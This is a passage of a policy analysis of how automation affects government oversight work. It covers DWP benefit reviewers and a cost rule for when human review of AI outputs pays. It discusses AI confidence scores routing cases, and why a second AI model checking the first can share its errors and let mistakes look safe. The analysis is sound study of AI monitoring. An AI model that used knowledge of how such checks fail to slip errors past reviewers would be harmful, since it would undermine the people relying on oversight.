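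The larger losses come from facts that can't be established from a database, such as whether two people live as a couple. Couling recalled that officials 40 years ago would ask whether the two shared a salt and pepper pot. Schofield told the committee that for most cases data is "only an indication", and that a person has to be involved when the data doesn't match the legal definition.

The agents mostly check what claimants have told DWP, rather than whether software applied the rules correctly. They do oversee a largely automated system in the sense that they correct payments it would otherwise keep making. But DWP hired them because fraud and error had risen, and it might have needed at least as many reviewers if caseworkers had calculated every payment by hand. The programme is good evidence that a government will pay for thousands of careful reviewers, though only weak evidence that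 automation creates such jobs.

DWP also has reviewers whose work has little to do with automation. In 2015 it gave staff wrong guidance on how to average the earnings of people claiming Carer's Allowance. It now expects to spend about two years reviewing up to 200,000 cases to find the roughly 26,000 people affected. A count of everyone who reviews past decisions would include these staff, even though they are correcting a human mistake.

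The machine-learning model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances probably supports far fewer jobs. In a letter to the committee, DWP said that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk, but it did not say how many they had reviewed. If staff reviewed five requests for each one they rejected, and spent an hour on each review, the work would occupy about seven full-time staff.

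### What a selection model would do to the reviewers' jobs

DWP has so far used simple rules to choose claims for review, and has chosen some at random. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose them, and that staff would still make all the decisions. The model may be one of four that the National Audit Office described as in development a year earlier. At that time, DWP expected to decide during 2025–26 whether to deploy them.

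A better way of choosing which claims to review could lead to fewer reviewers or more. If the model raised the share of reviewed claims that are incorrect from 20% to 30%, DWP could find as many errors as it did in 2024–25 with a third fewer reviews, or keep every agent and find 50% more errors.

The programme's finances suggest that DWP would keep the agents, at least for a while. It spent about £358 million on 1.15 million reviews over three years, or £311 each. DWP estimates that the errors they found will save £1,168 million, or about £4,800 for each incorrect claim. At those averages, reviews pay for themselves if at least 6.5% of the claims reviewed are incorrect. To save £3 for every £1 spent, which the government generally expects of counter-fraud work, about 19.5% must be incorrect. The share in 2024–25 was 20%, so DWP had little room to expand reviews and still meet that target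 unless it chose claims better. A model that helped it choose would make more reviews easier to justify.

These savings depend on DWP's assumptions about how long each overpayment would have lasted, and they leave out the time claimants spend finding documents. Only £581 million of the savings had reached the public finances by March 2025. Schofield told MPs that the programme had initially returned £7 for every £1 spent, then corrected the record to say that this was the return DWP had initially expected.

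The department is still expanding the work. It plans to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on Universal Credit reviews, and another £60 million to £70 million on similar reviews of Pension Credit. An October 2026 answer to Parliament also mentions up to 3,000 additional staff for counter-fraud teams. But in the same answer, the benefit fraud rate is 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0%. If it keeps falling, reviewers will find fewer errors and their jobs will be harder to justify. TP's contract runs only until June 2028, so DWP could let those reviewers go fairly easily.

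The October answer also shows how much a count of oversight jobs can depend on wording. DWP said it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That can remain true if the new model goes live, because the model would send claims to a reviewer, who would refer any suspected fraud to investigators. The official number of AI fraud referrals could therefore stay at zero even if thousands of people worked on cases a model had selected.

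### Governance posts in Washington and Brussels

American federal agencies cut their workforce sharply in 2025, while the number of AI uses they reported rose. The cuts came from a political campaign to shrink the government, and much of the increase in reported uses came from changes in reporting, so the two trends don't show that AI replaced the staff. In New York, where the law protects public employees' jobs from AI, a steady headcount would not show what those employees now do.

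Federal policy creates some governance roles. Vought's memo requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, but the agency can give the title to an existing official. Current staff can also take on the memo's other duties, such as independent review of impact assessments. A list of new posts would therefore miss some of this work, and a new title may not represent a new hire.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it roughly estimated that an organisation using a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time human oversight takes, where oversight is appropriate. The estimate excluded the supplier's compliance costs. At an assumed €40 an hour, this would pay for 125 to 200 hours of work, or around a tenth of a full-time post. A thousand such systems would need roughly 80 to 125 full-time staff.

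The estimate is for far less labor than DWP's 5,930 reviewers provide. At the benefits agency with a million decisions a year, 200 hours would allow about 0.7 seconds per decision, so the estimate can't include anyone reading individual files at that scale. It fits a trained employee who watches the system and steps in occasionally, which is roughly what the Act requires for most uses. The estimate was also a forecast for an average system under a draft law, so it doesn't show how many people agencies have since hired.

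### Good and bad supervisory jobs

The clearest evidence that tasks are changing comes from private companies. MIT's *Humans in the Loop: The evolution of work in early experiments with generative AI* (2026) studied more than 20 of them in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where the companies introduced generative AI, professional and technical workers increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out.

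The companies used the tools for three kinds of problem. Some had skilled staff who spent too long on simple tasks. Others needed advice from several experts and used AI to predict what those experts would have said. The rest wanted to help novices perform like more experienced staff. All three problems occur in a benefits office, but using AI for the last two makes supervision harder. A new caseworker who relies on AI for medical or legal advice is poorly equipped to notice when the advice is wrong.

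MIT's researchers compare these roles with older jobs supervising machines, which vary widely. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid work, though it can be intense. People who watch automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. The researchers expect a similar range with generative AI, from tedious checking of its output to skilled work interpreting and troubleshooting it.

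DWP's case reviewers seem closer to the skilled end. They interview people, judge evidence and can adapt the process, for instance by phoning first if they are worried about a claimant's welfare. But TP's agents can't decide entitlement and must hand those cases to civil servants. This keeps legal authority inside government, but the person who spoke to the claimant may not be the one who decides. If a model took over more of the evidence-reading, the outsourced work could easily become the tedious kind of supervision.

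The MIT study recommends interfaces that help workers understand what is happening, jobs that let them learn and move up, and training in judgement and subject knowledge. It found that companies used similar tools very differently, so managers can choose what the work becomes. Training for benefits reviewers would have to cover benefits law, how to question a claimant, and how the software works. The shortage of experienced staff behind the child benefit errors suggests that agencies need to start this training well before they launch a system.

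The study covered only companies, and those that let researchers in may manage the change better than most. Public agencies also have less freedom to redesign jobs, because the law determines who may decide a claim. The study is therefore better evidence of what supervisory work can be like than of how much of it governments have created.

### Changed tasks or new posts

On balance, the evidence fits a gradual change in existing jobs better than a large number of new posts created by automation. The MIT companies changed what their professionals did, and the Commission expected each system to need only a fraction of a post. DWP created thousands of posts, but mostly to deal with a rise in fraud and error. The evidence that tasks have changed is still weak for government, because hardly anyone has measured how officials spend their time.

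British departments don't seem to collect the figures needed to tell whether staffing has moved toward oversight, or at least don't publish them. When an MP asked how many DWP staff were in teams considering AI's impact on the welfare system, the minister's answer in September 2026 mentioned policy, operational and digital teams but gave no number. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the government lacks adequate data even on its digital spending, and criticised the claimed £45 billion a year in productivity savings from digitisation as hype. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026) found "indications" that the department's experiments had improved productivity, which is weaker evidence than a count of hours saved.

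To tell whether its staffing has moved toward oversight, an agency would need to record how many hours its staff and contractors spend deciding cases, checking software, handling disputes and governing the system, starting at least a year before it automates. Asking staff may not be enough. For example, caseworkers who review Universal Credit advances don't know which requests the model chose, because DWP removes the risk score and mixes in a control group to reduce bias. As a result, only the system's logs can show how much of their time the model accounts for.

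The agency would also need a comparison group, as in prospective benchmarking. In April 2024 DWP had 25 sites doing Targeted Case Reviews. For a year, it could give the new model to about half of them, chosen at random, and leave the rest with the existing rules. With so few sites, it could detect only a large effect on staffing. Randomly assigning individual claims to the model or the existing rules would give a much more precise estimate of the effect on errors found, but it wouldn't show whether managers responded by cutting posts or by reviewing more claims.

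The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told the auditors that Denmark has around 100 machine-learning models to help tackle fraud, while DWP had one in live use. The payrolls and time records of Danish agencies might therefore show sooner than Britain's whether such models create many oversight jobs.

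## How much of the checking can be automated

DWP is testing an AI model that would select which Universal Credit claims its reviewers see. This is a form of selective review, in which software settles some cases and sends the rest to people. An agency that uses selective review has to decide which cases are worth a person's time.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, h the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects the error, C the cost of the error and k the cost of the review. Without review, the agency should expect to lose p·C. With review, it pays k and still loses p(1 − h)C on average, because some errors get through. Review is therefore cheaper when

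p·h·C > k

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, offers plausible values for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. He assumes that an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes at $40 an hour, so k is $6.67, and that it corrects an error half the time. The ten minutes may be too high, since experienced caseworkers in one state needed less than five to check all of a household's income.

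Suppose software refuses a family $200 a month for six months, and 3% of such refusals are wrong. If C is $1,200, then p·h·C is 0.03 × 0.5 × $1,200 = $18, so a $6.67 review is worthwhile. For a payment with a 3% chance of being $60 too high for one month, p·h·C is only 90 cents, so the agency should make the payment without a review. A review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1.1% for the refusal and above 22% for the payment, or above 3.7% if the overpayment would continue for six months.

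The answer also depends on whose losses the agency counts. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more are due to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, and their share could exceed a billion dollars a year in some states. But auditors measure that rate from a sample of households that receive benefits, so wrongly refusing a family doesn't raise it. A state that cared only about the penalty would treat C as zero for refusals and spend all its reviewers' time on payments.

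The rule leaves out cases where reviewers change a correct decision to a wrong one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts these errors as a further drawback of review.

A short check can be worthwhile when a full one isn't. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers looked for errors planted in AI-written drafts. They caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. If 2% of drafts had an error, a full check of nine lookups would take 27 minutes and save 12 on average, while a single lookup would take three and save almost four. Yet when the reviewers could choose how much to check, nearly all of them checked either everything or nothing.

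### Confidence scores that send the wrong cases to people

To apply the rule, an agency needs an estimate of p for each case. Usually, the software scores its own confidence and the doubtful cases go to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that if the scores are accurate and all errors are equally bad, a fixed number of reviews does the most good on the cases with scores closest to 50%.

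AI systems' confidence scores are often not very accurate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and gave its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence level below which an answer would go to a clinician, and the other half to test whether the system and clinician together reached a target of 76% correct.

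GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. The difference came from the models' confidence scores. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet 5 had given the right one the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. With the same gap, a benefits agency that handles a million claims and spends 24 minutes on each review would need 24 more staff with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5.

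No clinician reviewed these answers, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. Every system then needed people to review more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%. The comparison is also rough, because a system that uses few confidence levels allows few cutoffs for deciding which cases go to a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could meet the 76% target only by sending every case to a person. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 overshot that target, with estimated results of 86% and 83%. A benefits agency would need a much higher target than any of those used here.

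The share of cases that people review can also change when staff reword a prompt. In *Beyond accuracy*, a November 2026 study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. Their accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then flagged any output with a score below 0.99 for human review, and the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight configurations.

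With the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. With a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were barely more accurate than the full set. An agency that made this change might see its review queue almost disappear and wrongly conclude that its software had improved.

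Yorke's study has serious limits. It covers one task and one old model, and Yorke lost the data for nine of the original 17 configurations. The review was hypothetical, so nobody knows what reviewers would have done with the flagged outputs. The study took the score from one point in the model's output, which in the step-by-step version may have been before the final answer, so the 0.9% may reflect a badly measured score rather than an overconfident model. An agency could easily make this mistake too, so it should retest its routing whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

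Even an accurate confidence score estimates only p, and a reviewer who can't find out anything new may not be able to settle a doubtful case. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how much human input is likely to improve the decision, so the ranking also takes h into account.

### Sampling the cases that software settles

If reviewers see only the cases where software has low confidence, they will miss those where it is confident and wrong. An agency can find these errors by checking a random sample of the cases its software settled. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that caseworkers on rule-based benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California often review sample outputs before they become final.

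SNAP's quality control goes further. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. The interview matters because a consistent file can still omit a second job.

Audit results can show whether the agency is sending the right cases to people for review. In the earlier example, reviewing a refusal was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 1.1%. If auditors found that 2% of the refusals that software settled were wrong, the agency should send more refusals to people.

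Lonkar shows that even when a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate stays above zero. If auditors find no errors in 300 random cases, the true rate could still be almost 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or nearly 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. Lonkar also proposes separate limits for the most serious errors, so that good average results can't hide them. For a benefits agency, this probably means taking a separate sample of refusals.

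### A second model that checks the first

A second model can read every case, which would be too expensive to have people do. In the system that Chohlas-Wood simulates, a caseworker makes a provisional SNAP decision, then a language model reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Because the reviewer knows where to look, the check takes five minutes instead of ten and corrects 80% of real errors instead of half. If four in five flags are real, checking a flag for even a $60 error that lasts one month costs $3.33 and is worth $38.40 on average.

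Chohlas-Wood ran the simulation on federal audit data for 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, DC) with error rates of at least 6%. Reviewers who used both the flags and a statistical risk score brought 26 of the 27 below 6%. With the risk score alone, they did so in 25, typically at about seven times the cost. No AI read a real case file, though. The 80% figures are guesses, and much of the cost advantage depends on them.

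In that design the model checks a person's work, but a model that checks another model may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given them too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judging model also made errors in the same places.

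Checking decisions with a second model helps less when the two models make the same errors. If a model makes 10,000 errors in a million decisions and a second model catches 80% of them, 2,000 remain. If the second model shares half of the errors and catches 80% of the others, 6,000 remain. The models would also agree on the shared errors, which would make those decisions look safe. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations of one model chose the same topic for 908 questions, and the human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of these. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but the eight configurations' answers were not independent.

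Giving the checker different evidence may help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 tasks that teams of AI agents had failed. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and the agents almost always ignored it. It estimates that an independent checker who read this evidence could have reached 74% of the failures. A language model made these judgements, and nobody reran the tasks with a checker to confirm them. Still, it seems sensible to have a second model open the payslip instead of reading the first model's summary.

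An agency might do better to buy a stronger model than to add a reviewer to a weaker one. In a small test in *Counting the Bandages*, neither approach let any errors through, but the weaker model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long.

### How stronger models change each term

As models improve, p should fall, unless agencies respond by giving them harder decisions. If only 0.1% of the refusals in the SNAP example were wrong, a review would save 60 cents on average and cost $6.67. Reviewing selected refusals could still be worthwhile. Suppose a million refusals include 1,000 wrong ones, and a second model picks out 10,000 refusals that include 500 of those errors. Each refusal in that group has a 5% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it would save $30 on average.

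It's less clear how well reviewers will catch errors as models improve. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, but better models can also help reviewers find them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check debt cases before a court rules against an absent defendant. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%.

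Backlogs push k, the cost of a review, back up because time spent on one case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in k, so a case needs a higher chance of error to justify a review. An agency that cuts its reviewers too quickly could therefore raise k for each remaining review.

A better model doesn't make a wrongful refusal less harmful to the family. C could even rise if agencies let software act on more of its outputs before anyone reviews them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action for AI agents in production.

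The rule also undervalues review because it is applied to one case at a time. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that reviews give people practice and provide feedback that can improve the software. These benefits are a reason to review some cases that fail the test.

### Where the law requires a person every time

An agency can't use selective review where the law requires a person to take part in every decision, however small p becomes. Software could still help decide how much time each case gets. If the benefits agency gave the riskiest tenth of its million claims 24 minutes each and the rest three, it would need 53 staff, compared with 31 if every claim got three minutes. Even the three-minute reviews would have to be meaningful.

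Where the law allows more automation, as the EU's AI Act does, a cautious option is to let software approve claims but never refuse them. This protects claimants from automated refusals, though wrongful payments would still go through. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid, in which software ranks households in a queue for people to judge but can't reject anyone.

### Less work or harder work

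There is a fairly strong case that machine checking will reduce human work where the evidence is already in the file. Flags make reviews faster, and more accurate systems need fewer reviews. To meet the 76% target in Chatrath and colleagues' study, people had to review 21.3% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 67.7% with the less accurate Kimi K2.7 Code.

The main reason to expect people to move to harder work is that some facts aren't in the file. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, AI flags alone brought error rates below 6% in only 19 of the 27 jurisdictions, because the model had no access to facts such as income that a claimant never reported. If it could detect those errors too, flags alone would be enough in all 27. The need for human checking therefore depends largely on how much outside information governments let the software use. Until it has access to such facts, people will have to establish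 them, much as DWP's case reviewers do when they interview claimants. Agencies may also demand greater accuracy as checking gets cheaper, and the SNAP penalty already gives states a reason to add reviews.

Automation could reduce the total hours of review while leaving reviewers with harder cases. Suppose the benefits agency's software settled the easy claims, and reviewers spent 90 minutes on each remaining claim instead of three minutes on every claim. Their total work would shrink only if they received fewer than about 3.3% of claims. At 2%, the agency would need 19 reviewers instead of 31, and at 5% it would need 47.
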